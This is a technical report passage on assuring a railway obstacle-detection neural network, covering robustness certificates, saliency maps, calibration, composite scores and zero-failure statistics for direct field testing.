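| Change to the image | Pixels affected | Change in each | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's coat is slightly darker | 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
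| The whole image is lighter by one of 256 brightness steps | 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 4 |
| Faint sensor noise | 1,000,000 | about 0.01 | about 10 |
| Low sun brightens a tenth of the image | 100,000 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Fog | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

The example detector's ODD excludes fog, but it includes low sun, which changes the image by almost as much.

The comparison is a little unfair, because ImageNet networks usually take images of about 150,000 values, for which the same fog has a length of 39. That is still 65 times the radius. Certified radii are also conservative. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports that the smallest disturbances a search found that broke the network were, on average, 3.4 times as large as the certified radii. The same ratio would raise the radius of 0.6 to about 2.

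The detector may still work outside the radius. In the experiment by Mahin and colleagues, fog reduced the overall score of four detectors without certificates by at most 0.15%, but it reduced their score for people alone by 9 to 13%. No one could have predicted either result from a radius of 0.6.

Training a network to withstand small deliberate disturbances can make it worse in bad weather. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), an ordinary network classified 72% of foggy images correctly, compared with 74% after the mildest such training and 52% after the strongest. The strongest training also raised accuracy on noisy images from 28% to 72%. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), however, found that training against tiny disturbances helped with many kinds of image damage, including damage much larger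 than the disturbances used in training, though fog and low contrast were difficult cases. A supplier therefore cannot assume that accuracy gains from this training extend to the weather on its line.

Some researchers have moved towards more relevant certificates. *DeepCert* (2021) describes haze as a blend of the image *x* with a uniform colour *C*,

*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*,

where *ε* is the density. A certificate for every *ε* up to 0.2 would cover a large change in the pixels, because it covers only changes that look like haze. Real fog thickens with distance, however, and hides a person at 610 metres long before it hides the ballast in front of the train. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) deals with networks that assign a class to every pixel, and its certificates can limit the share of labelled pixels that the network misses. That is much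 closer to what a railway needs.

Certificates for detectors that output boxes are less advanced. According to *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), guarantees are hard to obtain because a detector also has to place its boxes and remove duplicates. The team, which includes engineers from Alstom and the French railway SNCF, built a detector whose layers limit how far a disturbance can grow. When they also trained it against attacks, it scored up to 15 points higher under unfamiliar attacks than a standard detector with the same training. This is a useful security improvement, but it comes without a certificate.

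### SHAP and Grad-CAM

Explanation methods estimate which parts of the input produced a given output. SHAP does this by adding the parts in every possible order. The contribution of part *i* is the average of

*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*),

where *S* is the set of parts already present and *v* is the network's score. Suppose an image has two parts, a person and the rails. The score for "person" is 0.1 with neither part visible, 0.4 with only the person, 0.3 with only the rails and 0.9 with both. Adding the person raises the score by 0.3 if they come first and by 0.6 if they come second, so the person contributes 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the rails. An engineer might then worry that the network would miss someone standing on a level crossing, where the road surface hides most of the rail.

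Grad-CAM produces a heat map. A late layer of the network holds a stack of coarse grids *A*ₖ, each responding to a different visual pattern. The method calculates how strongly the score depends on each grid, uses the result as a weight *α*ₖ, adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

map = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ).

A heat map that is bright on the person and dark elsewhere suggests that the network's evidence for that detection comes from the person, but even this inference may be wrong. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that SHAP can misrepresent a model whose inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels nearly always are. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier checks in which some heat maps hardly depended on the network's parameters. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that an accurate map can also look wrong, because a network that relies on the background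 should have a map that is bright there.

A supplier who uses a plausible saliency map as evidence that the detector finds people is assuming that plausible maps go with correct outputs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this assumption on chest X-rays. They trained two networks on images from one American hospital and tested them on 25,554 images from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an image showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart.

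For each decision, they measured how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the chest. They then scored how well this measure separated correct alarms from false ones, with 0.5 meaning no better than random guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. They scored the network's confidence in the same way, measuring it by how far the output was above the alarm threshold. The results for one network were as follows.

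| Signal | Training hospital | Second US hospital | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map concentrated on the chest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Network's confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Heat maps did no better than chance at the first two sites. In Hanoi they carried some information, but less than the confidence score, which the software calculates anyway. Adding the heat map to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011 for either network, and in Hanoi it made the detector for this network worse. At the training hospital, predictions with concentrated heat maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were more often right, so the rule learned at the training hospital was wrong in Hanoi. A railway that tuned such a check on one line and used it on another would run the same risk.

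Chapagai and colleagues tested only one way of judging a map, some of the training hospital's labels were unreliable, and the images were chest X-rays rather than railway scenes. But the study's main result has a simple explanation that should also apply to trains. When a network confidently mistakes a shadow on the chest for a disease, its evidence is in the chest, just as it would be for a real disease. Similarly, if the regional train's detector mistakes a signal post for a person, the map will be bright on the post and will look sensible.

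People the detector misses are an even harder case. The X-ray networks gave a score for every finding in every image, so researchers could examine the findings that the networks missed. But a detector draws boxes only around what it reports, so nobody on a moving train would know that it had missed a person whose heat map needed checking.

### Confidence calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), this match often breaks down when conditions change. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the detections into bins by score and calculate

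ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |*a*ₘ − *s*ₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of detections in bin *m*, *N* is the total, *a*ₘ is the share of the bin that is correct and *s*ₘ is its average score. Zero is perfect. A low ECE shows that later software can take the scores of reported objects at face value, at least on average. It supports a claim about missed obstacles only if the detector reports nearly all of them in the first place.

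Suppose a recording contains 1,000 people and the detector produces 10,000 boxes. Of these, 9,900 have a score of 0.01, and 1% of them are correct. The other 100 have a score of 0.9, but only half of them are correct. Then

ECE = 0.99 × |0.01 − 0.01| + 0.01 × |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.004.

Despite this excellent-looking result, the detector finds at most 50 of the 1,000 people at a threshold of 0.5, and half its reports are wrong.

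*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes both weaknesses in this example: low-confidence detections cluster near zero, and a missed object has no score. The two best-known calibration measures designed for detectors also leave out missed objects, according to *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023).

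The road experiment by Mahin and colleagues shows what this means in the dark.

| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | People found, clear day | People found, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

YOLO11m was better calibrated at night than by day, but it missed a third of the people it had found by day. Faster R-CNN's expected calibration error (ECE) was 18 times as high at night as by day, yet it found slightly more people, though with many more false alarms. A supplier choosing between these two detectors by calibration would learn something about their false alarms but not how many people they miss.

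Calibration in the ordinary sense also gives little information about the threshold at which the detector will operate. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a threshold on clear days so that a detector missed no more than 20% of objects. At night the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Lowering the threshold for night images restored the 20% limit but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, whereas the regional train can tolerate only one needless stop in 1,000 hours.

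Their method has one advantage over ECE: it sets the threshold from the share of labelled objects missed. The guarantee holds on average for new images of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. This is close to direct behavioural evidence, and like that evidence, it also needs labelled encounters representative of the line.

### Composite scores and certification catalogues

A composite score combines several measurements into one number. Mahin and colleagues calculate a Weather Robustness Index by dividing a detector's average score in four bad-weather conditions by its score on clear days. They call a detector "moderately robust" if the result is between 0.80 and 0.89.

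| | Faster R-CNN | YOLO11m |
|---|---|---|
| Score on clear days | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Average score in fog, rain, snow and darkness | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Weather Robustness Index | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Rating | Moderately robust | Moderately weak |

YOLO11m scores higher than Faster R-CNN in every condition, but it gets the lower rating because its initial score was also higher. Faster R-CNN is rated "moderately robust" even though its score halves at night. Mahin and colleagues publish the separate figures, so a careful reader can see both problems, but a buyer who receives only the rating can't.

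Certification catalogues are broader. The scheme by Forster and colleagues draws on 38 standards, laws and guidelines, and offers 95 technical methods. It currently has 139 objectives: 62 on human oversight, 36 on reliability, 29 on transparency, 5 on cybersecurity, 2 on safety and 5 general ones. An applicant who met every objective except the two on safety would meet 98.6% of them. A sales department could easily calculate this percentage, although Forster and colleagues do not suggest it and acknowledge that many frameworks lack an accepted way to combine different risks.

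A similar difficulty arises with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) describes as equally important. They include technical robustness and safety, but also privacy and environmental well-being. Treating them as equal may be reasonable for public policy, but an equally weighted average would give 86% to a detector that scored zero on technical robustness and safety and full marks on the other six.

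Objectives in a catalogue can also leave the applicant to set the acceptance threshold, as ISO/IEC 42001 does with its risk criteria. For example, one of Forster and colleagues' objectives calls for suitable performance metrics, reasons for choosing them, and the expected performance on each data set.

Better designs exist. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives each of eight dimensions its own grade from 0 to 4. Anyone who combines the grades into a single figure must declare and justify the weights before scoring. Certain failures override other results. For example, an AI agent that takes unsafe actions in 20% of cases or more gets a safety grade of 0. The framework excludes real-time control, so a railway could borrow its reporting method but not its thresholds. TÜV AUSTRIA's (2025) catalogue for safety-critical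 AI includes risk-based minimum requirements and statistical tests on independent data. The test results would be direct evidence if the data came from the relevant type of railway, and an assessor should ask to see them separately from the certificate.

### Four faults and their repairs

An assessor who distrusts an indicator should work out which of four faults it has, because each needs a different repair.

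| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It measures the wrong property | A certificate for an image in which the network misses a person | Count only outputs that are correct |
| It uses the wrong data | A threshold set on clear days for a train that also runs at night | Measure on recordings from the line and its conditions |
| It averages away a weakness | An unchanged score in fog, although the score for people fell by 10% | Report people, and each condition, separately |
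| Its threshold has no link to risk | "Moderately robust" from 0.80 upwards | Derive the limit from the tolerable hazard rate |

Fixing one fault in an indicator leaves the others in place. Suppose the regional train's supplier replaces ECE with the share of encounters in which the detector reports the person in time. This is the right property to measure, but all the recordings are from midday. The supplier then adds dusk, which accounts for 5% of encounters on the line. The detector succeeds in 99.5% of midday encounters and 90% of those at dusk. The overall rate is 99.0%, which hides that the detector misses one person in ten at dusk. The supplier therefore reports dusk separately, but accepts the 90% because a published benchmark uses that limit, which was set without reference to this railway or its 1% target.

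The last fault is the easiest to overlook because a precise limit looks rigorous. A simple check is to calculate how many more obstacles the train would miss per hour if the limit were slightly looser. If the limit is on the share of encounters missed, the supplier can multiply the increase in that share by the encounter rate, but nobody can do the calculation for an ECE of 0.03, a certified radius of 0.6 or a robustness index of 0.80.

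### The case for using indicators

Indicators are quick to compute and available early. A program can count recordings per ODD unit in minutes, whereas staging 300 encounters may take weeks of track access. A data table can show in the first month that the supplier has only three recordings of people crouching at dusk, when it is still easy to film more.

Some trustworthiness indicators can reveal that a network has learned the wrong feature. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images with an added marker. The network learned to look for the marker instead of the object. On images without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heat map fell on the marker's usual position 92% of the time. A simpler kind of heat map located that position in only 56% of cases. According to the textbook, such tools work only if engineers know to check. For a detector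 that watches for people from a train, they might check whether the heat map for a person at a level crossing is bright on the barrier. If it is, they would have reason to expect the detector to miss people on open track, where there is no barrier, before testing it there.

Calibration also identified one weak detector in the road experiment. DETR already had an ECE of 0.44 on clear days, and it lost more of its score at night than any other detector. There is also some evidence that low robustness can be a warning sign. *RAT* (2025) found that images a network misclassifies tend to need a smaller disturbance to change the output than images it gets right, and that the size of this disturbance outperformed common confidence measures on many benchmarks. The method applies to classifiers, so it would not help when a detector draws no box around a person.

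A bad result on a trustworthiness indicator is usually more informative than a good one. Suppose one network in ten relies on a serious shortcut, and a day of work with heat maps detects 60% of those networks but also falsely flags 10% of the sound ones. An alarm raises the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 40%, so the supplier should investigate. A clean result lowers it only to 4.7%, which is far too high to justify leaving out a test. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of a quick, moderately accurate check.

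The strongest argument for indicators is that track tests cannot cover every situation. Testers have to choose which encounters to stage, and sparse data, strange heat maps or unstable outputs are better grounds for that choice than habit. Indicators can also help justify applying test results to conditions between those tested. If the detector succeeds at 200 and 400 metres, scores that change smoothly with distance make success at 300 metres more plausible than the two tests alone would.

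### What each indicator may support in a safety case

A supplier may use an indicator to support a claim about the property it measures, on the data used for the measurement. If the supplier also wants to use it to support the 1% target, the safety argument should state the premise linking the indicator to the target as a separate goal, with its own evidence. The table applies this rule to the regional train.

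| Indicator | Claim it may support | Premise that needs its own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality and coverage | The supplier recorded and labelled what the specification requires | The network learned from these data, and the ODD units capture what matters to it |
| Neuron coverage | None about safety, though it may suggest extra test images | Higher coverage finds more faults |
| Robustness certificate with certified accuracy | Correct outputs stay correct under disturbances up to a stated size | Disturbances on the line are no larger than that |
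| SHAP and Grad-CAM | Engineers looked for named shortcuts and investigated those they found | Plausible maps go with correct outputs, including where the detector reports nothing |
| Calibration | Later software may use the scores of reported objects in the conditions tested | The detector reports nearly every obstacle |
| Composite score | None, though it may serve as an index to the separate results | The weights and limits reflect the risk of missing an obstacle |

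Until there is evidence for the premise, a good indicator value cannot be used to lower the calculated hazard rate or to reduce the number of encounters that the supplier has to test. With or without that evidence, the supplier must explain a bad value or correct its cause, and then test the detector in the conditions where the indicator suggests it is weak.

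## Testing the detector's behaviour directly

The direct way to measure a detector's miss rate is to put obstacles in front of it and count the misses. If it reports all of 299 representative obstacles in time, its supplier can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 1%, the target borrowed from safe.trAIn. No published railway test comes near that number of obstacles. Most of the work is in making the 299 encounters representative of the line and independent of one another.

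### How many encounters without a miss

Suppose the detector misses each obstacle with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a detector at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.01 this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the test needs 299 encounters. "95% confidence" means that a detector that misses 1% or more of encounters would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the detector was to be good enough before the test.

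If the plan allows one miss, the testers have to add the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For *p* = 0.01 the smallest *n* is now 473. This longer test protects the public equally well, and a supplier with a good detector is more likely to pass it.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Pass rate if the detector misses 0.5% | If it misses 0.2% | If it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
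| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% | 99% |

A detector with half the target miss rate fails the shortest test nearly four times in five. The supplier should therefore choose a longer test unless its detector's miss rate is far below 1%, and it must choose before the first run. If the supplier plans for 299 encounters but extends the test to 473 whenever it sees one miss, a detector that misses exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

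The same reasoning applies to a rate per hour. If hazards occur at a rate *λ*, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), so *T* must be at least 3.0 / *λ*. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires about 30 million failure-free hours, which the operator's ten trains would take 750 years to run. Most of those hours would not test the detector, because it can miss an obstacle only when one is present. At one encounter per 10,000 hours, 30 million hours contain about 3,000 encounters, and testers could stage that many in a few years. The safety case would then have to rely on the operator's records for the encounter rate.

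### Why video frames are not separate tests

At 100 km/h, the regional train takes about two seconds to travel from 610 metres from an obstacle, where it comes into view, to 551 metres, where the brakes must take hold. A camera that takes 10 images a second provides about 20 images in that time, so a supplier with 299 images and no misses may have only 15 encounters. Fifteen encounters without a miss rule out miss probabilities above 18%, but a supplier that treated each image as a separate test would claim to rule out those above 1%.

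The 20 images are not independent because they show the same person in the same coat and light, in front of the same hedge. If the network finds the person in one image, it will probably find them in the next, which therefore adds little information. The usual scores for detectors have the same limitation. Tagiew points out that mean average precision measures performance on single images, not on a sequence in which a train approaches an obstacle.

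Tagiew instead proposes a graph as the metric. One axis shows the distance at which the system has detected a chosen percentage of the obstacles it approaches, and the other shows false alarms per hour. Adjusting the threshold moves the system along a curve, usually improving one measure and worsening the other. The regional train's target of detecting 99% of obstacles at about 600 metres, with one false alarm per 1,000 hours, is a single point on this graph. If a supplier publishes the whole curve, the assessor can see how much margin there is around that point.

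Encounters can depend on one another too. If testers drive at the same dummy at the same place 299 times, they have learned a great deal about one dummy. Survey statisticians correct for such repetition with an approximate formula,

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of runs at each place and *ρ* is the correlation between runs there, from 0 to 1. Suppose the testers make ten runs at each of 30 places and *ρ* is 0.3. The 300 runs are then worth about 81 independent ones, and a clean result supports a miss probability of 3.6%. Nobody can estimate *ρ* from a clean result, because there is no pattern of misses to examine. The safer course is to change the place, the dummy, its clothing and the time of day between runs, even though moving the equipment costs track time.

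### A good average with a dangerous class in it

Suppose the detector misses 40% of obstacles in a class that makes up 2% of encounters, and 0.2% of all others. Its overall miss probability is

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.996%,

so it meets the target. If the class is people lying on the track, the detector fails to see two in five of them.

In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) argue against purely statistical averages because they can overlook rare situations in which the system performs consistently poorly. Their alternative, SACRED, is a seven-step method for systems that exist only as a concept, and its motivating example is a fully automated Berlin S-Bahn.

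In SACRED, analysts turn the concept into a model of the area where the train will run, then look for hazards and sort them into physical ones (effects in the real world) and digital ones (how the computer represents an object). They check the list with people who run the railway, for example by interviewing drivers or reading incident reports, and repeat the search if they find a new source of hazards. After ranking the hazards by criticality, they plan what the train should do when detection fails and compare the design with available technology. Finally, they produce a safe operating concept, which states the limits within which the train may run.

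The first four steps are a sensible way to find the slices a test should cover. In their later interviews, Hunter and colleagues asked railway staff about the strangest item they knew of on a track. An hour-long interview with a retired driver might reveal a slice that no data specification contains. But the 2024 paper only introduces the method. It gives no test results and does not specify how many encounters each hazard needs.

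Statistical testing can also cover the rare class once someone has identified it. Ten staged encounters with people lying on the track would produce at least one miss 99.4% of the time. A random sample would need about 500 encounters to contain ten such people. SACRED can therefore help the supplier decide which situations to test, and the zero-failure rule determines how many tests to run. Some random sampling is still worthwhile, because it can include situations that neither drivers nor analysts thought of.

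Hunter and colleagues also propose listing rain and darkness as separate requirements, with no requirement for rain in the dark. This keeps the list short but leaves out combinations such as low sun on a dusty window, so the supplier should stage tests of at least the most common combinations.

### Testing 20 slices

If each of 20 slices must meet the 1% target, the zero-failure rule requires 20 × 299 = 5,980 encounters. If each staged encounter takes 15 minutes, including returning the train to its starting point, the whole test takes about 1,500 hours of track access, or 187 eight-hour shifts.

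The supplier does not need extra encounters to correct for making 20 comparisons, because the detector passes only if every slice passes, and any slice that does not meet the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the comparisons also make a good detector more likely to fail. One that misses 0.2% of obstacles in every slice has a 55% chance of passing any one of them, but only about six chances in a million of passing all 20. Looser limits for individual slices make the test feasible.

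| Limit in each slice | Clean encounters per slice | Total for 20 slices | Chance that a detector which misses 0.2% passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 0.0006% |
| 2% | 149 | 2,980 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 9% |
| 10% | 29 | 580 | 31% |

A reasonable compromise is to demonstrate a miss rate of at most 1% over the line's real mix of encounters and at most 5% in each slice. A slice needs 59 encounters if no misses are allowed, or 93 if one is. The 5% limit would still expose the detector that misses two in five people lying on the track. It would be too lenient where drivers do very well or where a particular group of people would bear the risk, so the supplier should set a stricter limit in those cases, such as for children at level crossings.

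### Four sources of encounters

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Staged trials | Misses of known obstacles at real speeds, with the train's own sensors and brakes | Misses of obstacles that nobody thought to stage |
| Recorded runs | Misses of a new network on encounters that cameras have already filmed | The train's reaction, and obstacles that the labellers overlooked |
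| Simulation | Faults that recur in dangerous or unusual scenes | The miss probability on the real line, unless real tests confirm it |
| Silent running beside a driver | False alarms, and how the detector copes with the line's weather and scenery | The miss probability, within any reasonable time |

Staged trials are the strongest source for the 1%, because the testers know that an obstacle is present and where it is. They also control the mix of obstacles, so they can stage as many crouching people in a week as would appear on the line in decades. The main weakness of staged trials is realism. Testers cannot ask a child to stand in front of a train, and an unheated dummy looks nothing like a person on an infrared camera.

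### The Dutch trials and their ten mannequin runs

The most informative recent field test took place between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 automated runs covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes. A safety driver was on board throughout. All the runs were in daylight, and most were in dry weather.

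To test obstacle detection, the team placed a mannequin on a track in the Enschede yard and drove towards it at 20 km/h. They made at least ten runs and reported no case of the system missing a real obstacle. Causes of false alarms included people standing behind the safety line on platforms and, in curves, trains on the neighbouring track.

Ten encounters without a miss rule out only miss probabilities above 26%. This limit applies only to a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest, in good light and at speeds between walking and cycling. The vest was a fair choice for a shunting yard, where most people on the track are staff, but would be a poor one for the regional train, because trespassers seldom wear reflective clothing.

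The distance the train covered adds little evidence about the detector. Between the yards the train ran at up to 125 km/h, but the stereo camera it used while moving detected people consistently only up to 50 metres away. The team estimates that the train can stop within 50 metres from 34 km/h but needs 247 metres from 80 km/h. On the main line, therefore, anyone on the track relied on the safety driver for protection.

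Early in the trials, problems with the collision avoidance system and its integration led the safety driver to intervene as the train approached obstacles. A test plan should state when counting begins and whether an approach that requires intervention is a failure, because otherwise the team can decide after seeing the result. The network also missed some obstacles in a validation set of 600 images, mainly distant ones and crowds. It could still have a clean record on the track, since a network can miss a person at 150 metres in one image and find them at 50 metres in a later one. The clean record therefore doesn't show whether the network can detect obstacles at 610 metres.

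Other trials provide less evidence about missed obstacles. ProRail's *Automatic shunting Oosterhout* (2023) describes a fully automated freight locomotive that used cameras and a radar to detect obstacles between 2020 and 2022, always with a driver on board to intervene. Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) defines test scenarios for the Czech regional line, including the train's reaction to obstacles. Written scenarios make it easier to repeat a test with the next version of the neural network.

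### Recorded runs

A recording is a useful test when it contains a whole approach and its labels follow each obstacle from its first appearance. Many railway recordings lack such labels. Europe's Rail's *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026) combines material labelled by sequence with material labelled frame by frame. A supplier can count encounters without further work only in the material labelled by sequence.

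There is also too little open data for testing. *RailGoerl24* (2025) lists seven open labelled data sets from 2019 to 2023 that include people in railway scenes, all relatively small. A supplier will therefore have to film most of the encounters itself.

The supplier also has to keep test recordings separate from training recordings. In the Dutch trials, the 8,835 training images and the 600 validation images came from the same series of tests. If neighbouring images from one run end up in both sets, the network is tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. Europe's Rail's *Development of Data Factory toolchain and perform ML AI model training* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which engineers adapted a detector using two public railway data sets and then evaluated it on newly recorded data as well.

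### Silent running beside a driver

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) describes silent running, another name for shadow mode, between Esslingen and Kirchheim, near Stuttgart. Because the conversion did not affect the train's existing authorisation, the detector can run passively on the public network. Siemens Mobility and S-Bahn Berlin arranged a one-year test through all seasons, according to RailTarget. According to RailMarket's *Siemens Mobility*, neither drivers nor passengers would notice the system working. This is an advantage because drivers who know about computer monitoring may behave differently.

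Silent running works well for testing the second part of the regional train's target, which allows at most one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit, the supplier needs about 3,000 hours without a needless stop. Ten trains run that many hours in four weeks. The supplier can easily investigate each stop the detector would have triggered, because the recording shows whether anything was on the track.

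Misses are harder to measure. If the same fleet met one obstacle per 10,000 hours, it would take 75 years to meet 299 obstacles. At one per 1,000 hours, it would take seven and a half years. The supplier also has to find out that an obstacle was there. If drivers noted 40 obstacles and the detector reported 36 of them in time, the detector missed 10% of the obstacles that drivers noticed. Nobody would have recorded an obstacle that both the driver and the detector overlooked, such as a person in dark clothes, and these are probably the hardest cases.

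Silent running allows a fair comparison with drivers, who set the minimum in every slice. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects the published distances at which drivers detect objects. In German field experiments the typical distance was 240 metres for a person, 400 metres for a person in a safety jacket, and under 60 metres for either at night. Russian experiments gave an average of 323 metres for an adult-sized target and 186 metres for a child-sized one. A driver would therefore fail nearly all encounters that require a report from about 600 metres, so a pass rate at that distance cannot show whether the detector recognises children better or worse than the driver. Comparing the distances at which the detector and the driver first report the child in each encounter would show the difference.

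The same paper presents 711 measurements from experiments in which 43 train drivers sounded the horn when they saw a coloured cube in a simulator. It gives reaction times but not the number of cubes that drivers missed, which is needed for a comparison with the 1%. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving this number from the raw data or from further experiments. They also note that obstacles are more common in experiments than in reality, so drivers in service may well be less alert than the measurements suggest.

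### What simulation can reveal

Simulation lets testers repeatedly place a lorry on a level crossing without damaging anything. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tested an automated shunting locomotive in a photorealistic model of a Munich yard. They placed cubes with edges from 0.5 to 3 metres on or beside its track and varied the situation over 56 runs.

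The locomotive reliably detected cubes smaller than 2 metres but failed to detect larger ones. Most testers would expect the opposite. The cause was the default settings of the program that grouped the laser measurements into objects. The locomotive also sometimes stopped for a cube on the neighbouring track. Its digital map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, so curves on the map did not match the real ones. When there was no obstacle in its way, the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

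Fifty-six runs were enough to find all three faults because each fault recurred whenever the conditions for it were present. The runs cannot be used to estimate a miss probability, because they were not a sample of what the locomotive would meet in service, and repeating a run with the same settings would mostly give the same result.

Schäfer and Cichon use cubes to avoid listing every possible obstacle. This works for the tested system, which only checks whether laser measurements show something in the train's path. It works less well for a trained network, which learns to recognise the kinds of object in its training images. Such a network could detect people perfectly and ignore a grey cube, or detect the cube and miss people.

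### How far simulated images resemble real ones

A network tested on simulated images may do better or worse on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, attributes this gap to differences in object appearance, surroundings, sensors, background complexity and scene composition. Sensor differences are likely to matter most when a person is 610 metres from the train, because the person covers few pixels and a small change in blur or noise can hide them.

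Some evidence suggests that findings from simulated images carry over to real ones. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) compared how hiding part of a car affects a network's performance on each kind of image. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the cases had exactly the same order of difficulty in both. The real images were partly artificial, because the researchers made them by cutting two cars out of photographs and placing one over the other.

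A high rank correlation between simulated and real miss probabilities supports using simulation to find difficult cases, but not to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, if the real miss probabilities in three slices are 1%, 5% and 20%, and the simulated ones are 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, the rank correlation is 1, but the simulation understates each probability by a factor of ten.

Schnitzer and colleagues set two requirements for the simulated data used with safe.trAIn's track detector. The first is that the network's performance on real and simulated images must differ by no more than a set limit. They considered this insufficient alone because the result depends heavily on which images the team compares, so they also required the network's neurons to produce similar outputs on both kinds of image. They do not claim that meeting both requirements would rule out a harmful gap between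 real and simulated images.

A more direct check for the regional train would be to stage 100 real encounters, reproduce each one in the simulator, and compare the distances at which the network first detects the obstacle. If the real and simulated distances agree within a few metres in every slice, the simulated results between those slices become more credible. Simulation therefore reduces the need for real encounters only after many have been staged.

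### The assumptions behind a direct test

Direct testing also rests on assumptions. The test supports the 1% only if the operational design domain (ODD) describes the real conditions, the test encounters represent those on the line, the labels are correct, and the tested detector is the one in service. It is easy to calculate the effect of each assumption being wrong.

Take the ODD first. If a share *q* of real encounters happens in conditions that the test left out, the miss probability in service is

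(1 − *q*) × *p*(inside) + *q* × *p*(outside).

Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of obstacles in the tested conditions and 40% in light drizzle, which the train's weather sensor fails to notice. If 3% of encounters happen in such drizzle, the overall miss rate is 1.7%. The supplier can allow for a small share of encounters outside the tested conditions by testing against a stricter limit. If it can show that this share is at most 0.5%, and assumes that the detector misses every obstacle there, it has to demonstrate a miss rate of at most about 0.5% in the tested conditions. That takes roughly 600 encounters without a miss, instead of 299.

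Samples can be unrepresentative even when the list of conditions is complete. For example, dummies do not run, carry bicycles or bend down to pick up a phone. The operator can compare the staged encounters with its records of near misses and add what is missing, but the records will contain few examples of rare behaviour.

Label errors are most dangerous when the labellers and the network miss the same obstacles. Suppose a set of recordings contains 302 people on the track. The labellers overlook three of them, in dark clothes in front of a dark hedge, and the network misses the same three. The test report then shows 299 encounters without a miss, although the network missed 1% of the people. Staged trials avoid this problem because the testers place the obstacles themselves and know where they are.

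The last assumption fails if the supplier raises the threshold after the track test to stop false alarms found in silent running, because the supplier then no longer has a test of the detector it delivers.

The objection is right, and it limits the claim to the tested conditions and version. Direct tests are still stronger evidence than robustness scores or heat maps, which depend on the same four assumptions and also on the premise that a good score goes with few misses. A robustness score from the wrong images or an old network is misleading too. With a direct test, the operator can check most of the assumptions by watching the line, inspecting the labels and comparing version numbers.

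### Ways to need fewer encounters

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes using the network's structure to choose the tests. It rejects plain random sampling for very small error probabilities because that takes too many images. Instead, it divides the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Any image in a class can be changed gradually into any other in that class without changing the network's answer. Testers then draw obstacle images at random until every class has appeared, which takes about 519 draws on average if there are 100 equally common classes.

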